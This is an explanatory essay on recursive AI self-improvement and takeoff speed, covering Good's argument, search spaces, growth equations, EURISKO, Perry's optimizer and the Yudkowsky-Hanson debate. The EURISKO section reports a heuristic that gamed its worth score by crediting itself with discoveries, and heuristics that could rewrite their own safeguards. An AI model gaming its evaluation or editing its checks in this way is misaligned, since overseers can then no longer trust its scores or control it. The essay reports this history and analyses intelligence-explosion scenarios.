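# Whether Narrow Self-Tuning Systems or General Learners Set the Speed of AI Self-Improvement

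## Self-improvement, search and generality

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps produce a better system, which then helps produce a still better one. Researchers and philosophers have discussed this process since the 1960s, mainly because it might speed up and take machines from roughly human ability to far beyond it, an outcome usually called an intelligence explosion. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI would make that transition, and the possibilities discussed range from minutes to centuries.

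Much of the disagreement about speed concerns the kind of system that does the improving. A self-tuning system improves its own settings or code within a fixed set of possible changes and keeps whatever raises a fixed score. A general learner can learn many unrelated kinds of task, including how to search for better designs. Self-tuning programs have been common for decades, so if they could drive an intelligence explosion, it might start from modest software. If only a general learner can, the pace depends on when such learners arrive and how good they are at research. In both cases, a person or system still has to find the improvements, and the number of possibilities to search and the resources needed to test each one may slow progress.

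### Good's argument

The classic statement is Irving John Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later quotations tend to omit.

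Good's definition of the machine covers every intellectual activity, so it includes skill at design by stipulation. Good did not ask whether a machine skilled at design and little else would do as well. In practice, he expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn from experience through positive and negative reinforcement, with an instructor teaching it much as one teaches a child.

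The paper contains very little about speed. Good came closest when he wrote that a machine of merely ordinary human intellect would be uneconomical to build, but that if anyone could build one, then "at double the cost" it could probably exhibit ultraintelligence. He was guessing, without offering support, that the step from ordinary to extraordinary ability is small. A fair amount of the later argument over takeoff speed is about whether he was right.

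Later writers also disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) reserved the term for systems that get better at getting better. A program that only tunes its parameters is self-improving, but not recursively. Buying more memory does not qualify, though engineering a faster type of memory would. Yampolskiy added that a recursive system should escape diminishing returns. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from the research organisation Forethought, applies the term much more widely. It includes cases where people still do almost all the work, where an AI builds an entirely new system, and where the gains soon die out. The wider usage is better for a question about speed, because the narrow one makes fast improvement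 part of the definition.

### Searching for improvements

Improving a design is a search problem. The search space is the set of all designs that a method could in principle try. The method proposes candidates from that space and ranks them by a score. Each trial, which consists of producing one candidate and testing whether it is better, takes time and computing power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the main figures in this debate, treats intelligence itself as search. His essay *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, on the site Read the Sequences, describes the power of a mind as its ability to "hit small targets in a large search space". Randomly rearranging the parts of a car will almost never produce a vehicle that travels, but an engineer can produce one fairly reliably.

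Search spaces grow very fast. A program with ten settings, each with ten possible values, has ten billion combinations. Trying them all at one per second would take about 317 years. If each trial means training a small model for an hour, it would take more than a million years. An eleventh setting would multiply the number of combinations and the search time by ten. The space is far larger when the search can change the program's text. A hundred characters drawn from the 95 printable ones on a standard keyboard can form around 10¹⁹⁸ strings, nearly all of them gibberish.

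Searching every combination is usually unnecessary because most problems have some structure. If a program has ten settings with ten possible values each, and the best value of each setting doesn't depend on the others, the settings can be tuned one at a time in a hundred trials. If the settings interact only within five separate pairs, five hundred trials are enough. If experience with similar programs rules out all but three values of each setting, 59,049 combinations remain, which is still a lot to test but no longer unreasonable.

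The savings depend on the knowledge being right. Someone who tunes interacting settings one at a time can end up at a combination that no single change improves, even though a much better one exists elsewhere. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) considered this problem for step-by-step "hill-climbing" and thought it less serious than it looks. He argued that the space of possible minds has so many dimensions that some path of successive improvements probably exists, and that a designer can also leap to a promising region some distance away, though this assumes the designer can see that far.

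So we can infer little about speed from the size of a search space. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) sets out, but does not endorse, a sceptical argument that starts from size. Most search spaces are exponentially vast and the easy finds go quickly, so each further gain of the same size would take an AI exponentially more work. How far this applies to AI design depends on how much structure the space has and how much of that structure the searcher knows. A self-tuning system has the knowledge its designers built in and the record of its own trials. A general learner could bring in knowledge from anywhere, and the case for its importance rests largely on that difference.

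### Where a system can be narrow

The terms "narrow" and "general" can apply to at least three aspects of a self-improving system: the source of proposed changes, the part that can be changed, and the test used to judge the result. People often apply them to the system as a whole.

Self-improving systems can propose changes in different ways. A genetic algorithm copies its best candidates, alters the copies at random and mixes them together, without modeling why any candidate did well. A more extreme method tries every possible program up to some length, which would find the best one if a computer could finish the search. Yampolskiy contrasts this brute-force approach with a system that has enough scientific competence to engineer and test its own replacement. Such a system could examine ten failures and form a hypothesis about what they had in common.

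Self-improvement also depends on which parts of a system can be changed. A program that may adjust only ten settings cannot reach a design that those settings do not express, however good its proposals. Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* gives two historical examples in which the level that did the optimizing was protected and stayed nearly fixed. Natural selection reshaped bodies for billions of years, but the bodies almost never changed how selection works; sexual recombination is one of the rare exceptions. People have likewise improved their tools and scientific methods without redesigning the human brain. Yudkowsky expects an AI that understands its own design and can rewrite all of it to break sharply with that history.

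A chess result or a suite of software tests quickly and easily measures one kind of performance, but no comparable test exists for whether a research direction is promising. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that much recent progress in AI has relied on training with verifiable rewards, on tasks where a program can check the answer. Performance may plateau where no such check is available, and according to the paper, even unlimited computing power might not fix this with current designs and training methods.

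A self-improving system can be general in how it generates changes, in what it can change, or in how it tests the results, and narrow in the others. Natural selection works on crudely generated changes, but those changes can affect almost everything about an organism, and the process has produced animals as complex as cats. An AI agent built on a large language model might be able to rewrite only its scaffold, the surrounding program that supplies its instructions and tools. Its changes can draw on most of what people have written about software, but the underlying model stays fixed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* predicts that such a loop will produce some gains but is very unlikely to take off. If the agent could also rewrite the model, but the only test were a single coding benchmark, the test would be the narrow part. The agent might become superb at that benchmark, with no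 assurance that it would improve at anything else. An argument that "narrow" systems stall can therefore be right about one of these cases and wrong about another.

### From search to speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) offers a formula for takeoff speed. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, gives the rate of change in intelligence as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected the effort to grow, especially once the system itself contributes most of it, and thought recalcitrance would probably fall. He therefore considered a takeoff lasting minutes to days, or months to years, more likely than one lasting decades or centuries.

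The same summary describes the formula as true by definition, which seems fair, so drawing any conclusion from it requires an assumption about how recalcitrance behaves. Sebastian Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) considers two cases. If a system's effort rises in step with its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in step with intelligence, the two effects cancel and growth is linear, with no explosion. Benthall suggests that recalcitrance might rise because a system makes the easy discoveries first and then has to search for harder ones. In the terms used above, recalcitrance is roughly the number of trials an improvement takes multiplied by the resources each trial uses. Benthall did not consider the argument decisive against an explosion.

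Chalmers identified the weak point of Good's argument as the proportionality thesis, the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds and each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But a 10 per cent gain might yield only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, in which case the total improvement would never exceed about 21 per cent. Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear fission pile and describes the same issue in terms of a return on reinvestment, k, which is how much further improvement one unit of improvement yields in the next round. The process fades if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

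Most mathematical models use a continuous version. Let A stand for the system's ability and t for time, and let the rate of growth be proportional to A raised to some power p:

dA/dt = cAᵖ

Here c is a constant that fixes the starting pace. Under Bostrom's formula, p is 1 if effort is proportional to A and recalcitrance does not change. If recalcitrance rises with ability, p is below 1, and if it falls, p is above 1. The table starts every case at A = 1 with an initial pace of one unit a year and shows how long each successive tenfold rise takes.

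| p | Ability after t years | From 1 to 10 | From 10 to 100 | From 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + t | 9 years | 90 years | 900 years |
| ½ | (1 + t/2)² | 4.3 years | 13.7 years | 43.2 years |
| 1 | eᵗ | 2.3 years | 2.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 11 months | 33 days | 3.3 days |

When p is below 1, growth continues, but each tenfold rise takes longer than the one before. When p is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every tenfold rise takes the same time. When p is above 1, these times shrink so fast that they add up to a finite total, one year in the bottom row, and in the equation A goes to infinity at that point. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally; the usual view is that some limit would make the model stop applying first. Other equations give growth faster than any exponential without reaching infinity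 in a finite time.

The value of p also depends on how one measures ability. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale. But Elo is logarithmic in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so those odds have grown roughly exponentially. This gives p = 0 on the Elo scale and p = 1 on the odds scale. There is no agreed scale for intelligence in general.

### Three positions

Yudkowsky argues that a system tuning itself within a fixed space soon runs out of improvements to find, so the pace of self-improvement depends on a general learner that can also improve how it searches. Others deny that a system has any single general ability to amplify, and expect progress to come from many separate skills that improve at different rates. A third group holds that skill at AI research alone is enough to drive the acceleration, even in a system mediocre at most other work.

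## The case that self-tuning stalls and a general learner sets the speed

For decades, programmers have run programs on the programs' own code, usually getting a gain or two and then nothing more. Yudkowsky's case begins with this record, and few people dispute that the early programs stalled. It is harder to establish what a general learner would do in their place, and Yudkowsky's main evidence comes from the evolution of the human brain.

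### A compiler run on itself

A compiler translates human-readable code into instructions a processor can run. An optimizing compiler also rearranges those instructions so that the program runs faster while giving the same output for every input. Since a compiler is itself a program, a programmer can run it on its own code and get a faster compiler. Running the faster compiler on the same code again normally brings no further speedup, because it follows the same logic as the original, only more quickly, and so produces the same result.

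Yudkowsky allows for an exception. Suppose the compiler has too many possible optimizations to search in the time available, and uses whatever it has found when time runs out. A faster compiler will then get further through the search. If the first round makes it 20 per cent faster, the new version does 1.2 times as much searching and finds a speed-up of 24 per cent over the original. The next version does 1.24 times as much and finds 24.8 per cent. Let x be the speed-up at which another round changes nothing. A compiler running at 1 + x times the original speed must then find a speed-up of exactly x:

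x = 0.2(1 + x)

So 0.8x = 0.2 and x = 0.25, which means the compiler never gets more than 25 per cent faster. Successive rounds add 20, 4, 0.8 and 0.16 percentage points, each a fifth of the one before, so the return on reinvestment, k, is 0.2.

This sum assumes that the speed-up stays proportional to the amount of searching, which Yudkowsky calls unrealistic. A compiler would probably find the easy savings first, which would put the true limit below 25 per cent. Under the same assumption, a compiler that became 120 per cent faster in the first round would reach totals of 264 per cent, then 437 per cent, and keep climbing. No real compiler does this, because a program that must keep the same behaviour contains only so much waste to remove. The arithmetic shows how gains fade when k is below 1. We should expect a low k because the compiler has a fixed list of permitted changes, and running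 faster doesn't add new kinds of optimization to that list.

### EURISKO

An obvious response is to let the program extend the list. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began work on such a program, EURISKO, in 1976. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built.

EURISKO grew out of the failure of an earlier program, AM, which explored mathematics. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, by the journalist George Johnson (1984), reports that Lenat gave AM 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next, such as looking for extreme examples of a concept. AM moved from sets to arithmetic, then to prime numbers and a version of Goldbach's conjecture. After about 200 discoveries it began to produce nonsense, such as numbers that are both odd and even, and the share of good concepts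 fell from 62.5 per cent to below 10 per cent. Its heuristics had been adequate for sets but gave poor guidance about numbers. Lenat wrote some new ones by hand, which helped slightly, and then decided that the program should find its own.

EURISKO therefore stored heuristics in the same format as its other concepts. Each concept was a record with named slots, including one for its worth on a scale up to 1,000. A heuristic's slots also held its conditions and actions. Heuristics were themselves concepts, so a heuristic that could modify concepts could also modify heuristics, including itself.

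*EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 paper on the program of that name, gives an example. One heuristic had often succeeded, and another recommended generalizing anything that often succeeds. The program copied the successful heuristic and replaced an "and" in the copy's conditions with an "or". The new conditions marked the copy as relevant much more often, but it never actually was, so the program deleted it. The program then wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, one of which forbade replacing "and" with "or" in a condition. It followed each of these with only a certain probability, recorded how they performed, and eventually kept one of them and a variant of another.

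Making this work took about six years. At first each heuristic consisted of two large blocks of code, and changing a large block nearly always broke it. Lenat gradually split the blocks into many specialized slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to three. The same crude operations for combining and altering code then began to produce useful heuristics fairly often. EURISKO also added new kinds of slot, about one for every seven heuristics it found. This let it change the vocabulary it used to describe its options, which no compiler can do.

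EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Each ship had about 50 design parameters with roughly ten values each, which allows around 10⁵⁰ designs, and a fleet could contain up to 100 different ships. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand and started the program with a conventional fleet. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle, and looked for rules explaining why the winning design won. It then used those rules to restrict its next alterations. Johnson puts the total at some 10,000 battles, and Lenat reports 1,300 hours of computer time, which comes to about eight minutes per battle.

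Most human players entered fleets of about 20 large ships, each built around one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It won the 1981 national tournament, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organizers then changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet. Many of its specific design rules no longer applied, but more general ones still did, such as a preference for nearly extreme solutions. The program also designed a useful component for three-dimensional computer chips and found a bug in the programming language it ran on.

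EURISKO had a good deal of help with this. After about every 12 hours of machine time, Lenat went through its results, removed heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and EURISKO 40%, and said neither could have won alone. He did not expect the loopholes it had found in the rulebook to be of much use to a real navy. There is also no independent check on most of this. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that nobody had confirmed Lenat's results and that he had never released the code. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, by a programmer using the name White_Flame, describes finding the code in Stanford's public archives in November 2023, and *EURISKO*, a repository by seveno4, explains how to run it.

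### Why it ran down

EURISKO made useful discoveries in several fields, but its improvements to itself did not lead to enough further improvements, and eventually Lenat could not get it to improve any more. Yudkowsky attributes this to a lack of insight, by which he means abstract knowledge that lets a searcher skip most of the search space. EURISKO could rewrite even the rules that rewrote its rules, but it chose changes blindly or by simple procedures.

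His dialogue *Surprised by Brains* explains what he thinks was missing. Two observers who have only ever seen natural selection argue about whether brains could design things faster. The sceptic assumes that each design has to be tested to find out how good it is, which would take millions of tests. The believer answers that testing a few designs can reveal something about untested ones. In a space with that kind of structure, a mind can work out where the good designs probably are and go straight to them. One commenter objected that the space of all possible programs has no such structure as a whole, and another replied that programmers do very well working in the parts that have it.

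Lenat was optimistic about EURISKO in his 1983 paper, but the paper contains a fair amount of support for this diagnosis. EURISKO could modify the code that controlled it, but its attempts always introduced bugs. Its most general methods, such as generating candidates at random and testing them, hardly ever produced anything useful. Lenat estimated that a heuristic took about ten times as much effort to test as an ordinary concept, because the program might have to use the heuristic to produce a dozen new concepts and then test those. Testing an improvement to the search therefore took more effort than testing an improvement to a spaceship, and EURISKO had no good way of choosing which tests to run.

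The program's heuristics could also exploit its scoring. One new heuristic quickly reached a worth of 999, nearly the maximum, but Lenat found that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Because the heuristics could alter any safeguard he wrote, Lenat had to make a small part of the code impossible for them to modify. More insight might not have solved this problem, since a cleverer program might have found better ways to exploit the scoring.

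Lenat came to a different conclusion about why such programs stop. In the 1983 paper he put most of the blame on poor representation, meaning that the format in which a program stores its knowledge is badly suited to the changes it makes. Later he blamed the programs' lack of knowledge. *When Will Machines Learn?* (Lenat 1989) argues that learning takes place at the edge of what the learner already knows, often by analogy, so a system that knows little learns slowly. Lenat estimated that EURISKO knew about ten thousand things and that a six-year-old child knows about a billion. He and the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum also argued that general methods alone do not constrain a search enough. A system may need to search for a good search method, but that regress has to end in something it already knows.

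Lenat's remedy was Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge by hand. In 1989 it had about half a million entries. He expected it to have a hundred times as many by the end of 1994 and to learn mostly on its own after that. Cyc did not make that transition on schedule, and people were still entering knowledge by hand many years later.

Both explanations imply that a program like EURISKO will stall, and we can't tell from its history which is right, because it had too little of both insight and knowledge. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was a waste of Lenat's talent, because he believed a mind needs something that generates knowledge, which no number of typed-in facts will supply. Cyc's slow progress supports his view, though facts in a different form might have worked better. The speed of self-improvement also depends on which explanation is right. If insight is the bottleneck, one improvement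 to the learner could immediately improve everything it does, including its work on further improvements. If knowledge is the bottleneck, even an excellent learner will need time to acquire a lot of it, some of which will have to come from experiments.

### Perry's optimizer and the bootstrap fallacy

In 1984 Mike Perry tried a more direct version of the idea for his doctorate. The programmer Hal Finney describes the design second-hand in *Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI* (1999). Perry started with two identical copies of a program, which Finney calls the doctor and the patient. The doctor altered the patient's heuristics, then tested it on a task such as the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. The patient had a fixed amount of time, and the quality of its answer served as its "IQ". After a while, Perry replaced the doctor with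 a copy of the improved patient, hoping it would be better at improving patients.

The second doctor found a few more improvements, but after two or three rounds the process stopped because the latest doctor could find nothing else to change. Finney points out that Perry had deliberately made the starting program very simple and that it had few kinds of change available, so the result doesn't rule out self-improvement in general. The test may also have been a weakness, because Perry's scheme would compound only if whatever made a patient better at finding routes also made it better at redesigning programs. There is no strong reason to expect that of a small set of heuristics.

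Finney's own analysis raises a problem that the compiler example leaves out. As a program gets smarter it usually gets more complicated, which makes it harder to improve again. He suggests dividing the percentage by which a program gets smarter by the percentage by which it gets more complicated. A program that becomes 50 per cent smarter and only 25 per cent more complicated is well placed to improve itself further. If complexity instead grows by twice the percentage that ability does, the difficulty of the next improvement outpaces the program's ability to make it. Nobody can measure this ratio, because neither quantity has an agreed scale, but the concern is reasonable. It also applies to general learners, since a very capable AI would presumably be hard to understand too.

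By the 2000s, failures like these had led to a dictum, the "bootstrap fallacy", that no machine can improve itself without limit. *Self-improving AI* (John Storrs Hall, 2007) examines the arguments for it. The historical argument is that learning programs either stayed within a predefined area or depended on people to program in whatever they "learned". Hall noticed the same limit in genetic programming, which applies genetic algorithms to program code. The theoretical argument is that every learner has to favour some kinds of answer over others, and a stronger preference makes it faster within its area but narrower overall. Any learner fast enough to be useful would then be too narrow to improve itself indefinitely.

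Hall separates this question from whether people can build an AI as intelligent as themselves. People might build such an AI, and it might build another at the same level, without either people or the AI being able to build a more intelligent one.

Hall nevertheless rejects the dictum, largely because of two counterexamples. The first is evolution, which also searches and builds on what it finds. If the logic of the bootstrap fallacy held, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. The second is science. Individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions, but a scientific community has members with different biases, and eventually someone's bias fits the problem. Hall could see no upper limit to what science as a whole can learn. A machine that reproduced the work of a scientific community would therefore have no fixed limit either.

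This supports half of Yudkowsky's case. Hall agrees that the programs that stalled were below some threshold of generality and that systems above it need not stall. But he sets the threshold at a whole community of AIs with the ability of research scientists, and concludes that any takeoff would be slower than people had imagined. He bases his estimate of that ability on the claim that a scientist needs an IQ of about 140, which is weak evidence. He also expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. Programming has since become one of the things AI does best, which removes one of his reasons for expecting a delay.

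### Return on reinvestment and the time it takes

Yudkowsky's full definition of intelligence is efficient cross-domain optimization, which adds two conditions to the skill at search described earlier. "Cross-domain" excludes specialists such as the beaver, which builds good dams and not much else, whereas people build dams, hives and spacecraft with brains that did not evolve for any of them. "Efficient" excludes brute force, which can find almost anything given unlimited time. On this definition, AI design is one domain among many, and a system that became more intelligent would get better at it along with everything else. The compiler and EURISKO lacked this link between becoming more capable in general and becoming better at AI design. EURISKO's skill at designing fleets, for example, did very little for its ability to write heuristics about heuristics.

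Whether such a system would take off depends on k, a symbol Yudkowsky borrowed from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces by splitting atoms. As Yudkowsky recounts, Enrico Fermi's team produced the first human-made self-sustaining reaction on December 2, 1942, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago. Fermi had calculated that the reaction would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers, so his team inserted neutron-absorbing rods before adding the 57th. They then drew one rod out in stages, and the neutron count rose and levelled off each time. After a final pull of twelve inches, it doubled every two minutes until they shut the pile down 28 minutes later, long enough for 14 doublings, or a roughly 16,000-fold increase.

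At that point k was only 1.0006. A doubling then takes about 1,155 generations of neutrons, so the average generation in Fermi's pile lasted around a tenth of a second. Most neutrons appear almost immediately when an atom splits, but about 0.6 per cent come later, from the decay of the fragments. Without these delayed neutrons k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out, so it could grow only as fast as they arrived. If the immediate neutrons had reached 1.0006 by themselves, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. In a nuclear bomb k may be about 2.3, which multiplies the neutrons about four thousand times in ten generations.

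The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on k and on the generation time, which for AI is the time an improved system takes to produce the next improvement. An AI whose improvements all required new chip factories could have a k well above 1 and still take years per round. In the scenario Yudkowsky calls an intelligence explosion, the AI gets a k well above 1 from quicker methods alone, such as rewriting its software or moving onto more servers. He supposes that by the time it exhausts these methods, it can develop new hardware much faster than people could. He contrasts this with a k only slightly above 1, where AI speeds up growth across the whole economy and people have some time to react.

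Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the computer mouse. Its inventor, Douglas Engelbart, hoped that a team building tools could use them to build better tools, and eventually outpace everyone else. Yudkowsky supposes for the sake of argument that computers made people 10 per cent better at some of this work. But the mouse did not design better mice, and most of the work still depended on human brains that were no better than before. He writes that we might have had reason to worry if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

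None of this shows what k would be for an AI, and Yudkowsky intends Fermi's pile as an illustration, not as evidence. Fermi could predict how it would behave because he understood neutrons and uranium, but Yudkowsky says nobody understands the possible designs of minds that well. To argue that k could be large, Yudkowsky uses the one case in which a process has produced general intelligence.

### What human evolution suggests

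Natural selection hardly changed while it improved our ancestors' brains, so the amount of selection on a lineage is very roughly proportional to time. Suppose each further gain in intelligence required ten times as much design work as the last. If evolution took about two million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early ape-like relative, to *Homo erectus*, it should have needed about 20 million more to reach *Homo sapiens*. But the second step took no longer than the first, and the whole human line split from the chimpanzee line only about five million years ago, by Hall's date. Yudkowsky infers that better design did not become exponentially harder to find, at least up to the human level.

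Brain size offers similar evidence. The human brain is more than three times as large as a chimpanzee's and uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Selection would normally keep enlarging such an organ only if each increase led to more surviving offspring despite the extra energy it used. The believer in *Surprised by Brains* says this does not look like diminishing returns. The sceptic suggests that the cause was probably just sexual selection. In that case, large brains may have spread because they attracted mates, and their growth would be weak evidence that intelligence is valuable for solving problems.

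Size was evidently not the only thing that mattered. Hall notes that Neanderthals had brains about 10 per cent larger than ours, yet he says their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years. He attributes the difference to how the brains were organized, arguing that *Homo sapiens* had a general-purpose ability to learn while Neanderthals had more specialized ones. Archaeologists have since found evidence that Neanderthals were more inventive than this, so the contrast is weaker than it looked in 2007. The distinction between size and organization matters for an AI because extra size means paying for more computing power, while a better organization could run on the machines it already has.

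Yudkowsky points out that farming, science and computers made human progress compound even though people have never redesigned their own brains. He therefore expects much steeper growth from an AI that can use its gains to make its mind larger or faster and to improve how it learns.

He calls the comparison of evolutionary intervals "incredibly oversimplified", and it has serious gaps. Nobody can tell whether the two steps were equal gains, because there is no scale for comparing the minds of extinct species. If selection for intelligence grew stronger over time, the second step could have involved much more selection in the same number of years. And even if the later steps were no harder for evolution, they might be harder for engineers, who search in a very different way.

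The main objection is that culture, not brain design, accounts for most of what people can do. Humans with brains much like ours lived by foraging for well over 100,000 years. Later generations lived differently because they inherited more knowledge, and a person who grew up without that knowledge would invent very little of it alone. Hall, who favors the general-intelligence side, concedes much of this. He says that people rely on remembered and copied skills "almost all the time" and that individual creativity adds very little. If the objection is right, one change in the brain let our ancestors learn reliably from each other, and the enormous gains that followed came from accumulated knowledge. A modest further improvement in brain design would then bring a modest benefit. Robin Hanson, an economist and Yudkowsky's main opponent in this debate, has pressed objections of this kind.

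The usual reply is that culture requires brains that can take part in it. Chimpanzees share most of their genes with us, and people have raised some of them in human homes, but they have never joined in building up knowledge. The believer in *Surprised by Brains* expects that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than the chimpanzee's contribution is worth. He doesn't claim to know why a few million years of evolution could make so large a difference, but he suggests several possible reasons. For example, slightly better abstraction might let a brain move through the search space much faster, or a brain might have become capable enough to control itself.

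A commenter under the dialogue suggested that chimpanzees also fell behind because useful genes cannot cross between species. Ideas do pass between people, by imitation and conversation, which limits how far the first person or group to have one can pull ahead. It therefore matters whether improvements in AI would spread the same way. The answer in the same discussion was that humans, at least, could not adopt them, since people can copy better tools but cannot upgrade their own brains.

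The reply shows that culture depends on brain design, but not that the next improvement in design would bring a comparable gain. If the great change was gaining access to accumulated knowledge, a species can do that only once, and an AI trained on human writing has already done it. Evolution gives fair reason to doubt that intelligence becomes drastically harder to improve before it reaches the human level. It is much weaker evidence about what happens above that level, where an intelligence explosion would take place. Another commenter called the dialogue a brilliant parable for the possibility of sudden change, with no bearing on its probability. The evolutionary argument as a whole does bear on that probability, but only slightly.

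### Byrnes and the algorithm still to be found

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about future AI, made the argument more specific in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks the human brain relies on a fairly simple core learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. People have used the same kind of brain to invent language, mathematics and space travel, most of which evolution could not have prepared them for. Byrnes expects large language models, which learn mainly by predicting human text, to level off before reaching superintelligence. He expects someone to find the missing algorithm eventually, and guesses that once the new approach begins to look impressive, it might need only another 0 to 30 person-years of research to go far beyond human ability.

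In this version a general learner sets the speed, but recursive self-improvement is not essential. A small group of human researchers could make the decisive discovery, and the resulting system would be powerful because its way of learning was so much better. It could improve itself afterwards, but the initial jump does not require k to be above 1.

We can now test the forecast about language models, and it has not fared well. By late 2026, systems built on them had proved famous open conjectures in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. This is hard to describe as recombining what people had already written. In partial defence of Byrnes's position, mathematics and programming both offer the automatic checks that recent training methods rely on, so strong results there do not prove that the same systems could build up a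 new science in which every test is slow or ambiguous.

The claim that a better algorithm exists has stronger support. A child learns to speak and reason from roughly a hundred million words or fewer, while a large language model trains on many trillions. The comparison is not entirely fair, because children also learn through their senses and inherit brains shaped by evolution, but the difference is large enough to suggest that much more efficient learning is possible. An AI with such an algorithm could master a new field from far fewer examples, and perhaps with far less computing power.

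Even so, the success of language models makes a sudden jump less likely. Byrnes imagined the new algorithm overtaking systems that had stalled well below human researchers, so nearly all of the advance would come at once. The more existing systems can already do when someone finds the algorithm, the smaller the jump will be. They may also help find it, and the discovery would then be one step in a process already under way.

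Language models partly support both sides of the older dispute between Lenat and Yudkowsky. They are general learners in the sense used here, and they became so by absorbing an enormous amount of knowledge, much as Lenat thought a machine would have to. But they learned it from text through a general procedure, rather than from people entering facts one at a time, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Neither predicted that generality would arrive over several years through many models, each needing more data and computing power than the last.

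## The case that no single general ability exists to improve

Robin Hanson argues against a single general ability. He uses "intelligence" to mean average performance across many mental tasks, and he thinks a mind does each task by combining many modules, specialized components that each do a limited job. Making the whole mind much smarter would require improving most of its modules, so Hanson expects AI to advance through many small improvements by many groups. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts from his debate with Yudkowsky about this on a shared blog in late 2008.

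### Thousands of modules

Hanson estimates that a system that performs well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules. Innovation involves a similar range of tasks, so a much better innovator would need thousands of much better modules. If a system had 1,000 equally important modules, doubling the quality of one would raise average quality by only 0.1 per cent. Hanson does not think a project the size of the Manhattan Project could produce enough innovation to improve them all.

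Hanson argues that modules alone would explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that can be read as evidence of a common underlying ability. Suppose a brain has no general ability, only 100 modules whose quality varies independently from person to person, and each task uses 40 of them at random. Any two tasks will share 16 modules on average, so scores on them will correlate at about 0.4, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

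Hanson also thinks that architecture, the overall arrangement of a system's parts, matters less than getting many details right. He worked in AI research for nine years, until the early 1990s, and never saw one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. His book *The Age of Em* gives 15 reasons to doubt that one AI could suddenly outgrow the world, which Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in full in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. They include the claims that architecture made only a modest difference in 60 years of AI research, and that brains resemble cities and ecosystems, which depend on many capable details. A commenter complained that the studies Hanson cites are weaker than his wording suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed.

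Another of the 15 reasons is that progress in algorithms seems to follow progress in hardware. In Hanson's account, good ideas usually exist already, but nobody can use them until computing becomes cheap enough. A project with unusually clever software would then have to wait for better chips, like other projects.

The history of neural networks fits this fairly well. Researchers built simple ones in the 1950s, but large ones became practical only with fast graphics chips. Hardware is still growing quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. But cheaper hardware explains only part of the progress. Tillman (2026), writing in Forethought's newsletter, thinks AI progress probably sped up because models began using more computing power when answering a question, mainly by writing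 out long chains of reasoning. That takes a lot of hardware, but researchers also had to find a way to train models to use the extra computing power well.

### The blacksmith and the search engine

Hanson thinks it is a mistake to imagine one project inventing superintelligence, and he compares it to a mistake someone in the year 1000 might make about industry. If this person heard that a powerful thing called "industry" was coming and that it involved iron and coal, they might picture a blacksmith forging an industry in his workshop and then using it to rule the town. Industry actually took thousands of inventions and exists in thousands of places.

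His comparison with modern firms is easier to check. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), he said that Google's software gave it a large advantage in its industry but a small one relative to the world economy. Rivals also copy innovations or trade for them. During the Industrial Revolution, Europeans were better than others at producing new technology, but they still needed to trade with the rest of the world, so the technology spread. Hanson allows that prehistoric innovators sometimes gained a decisive advantage, as early humans did over other species, because the losers could not copy or trade with them.

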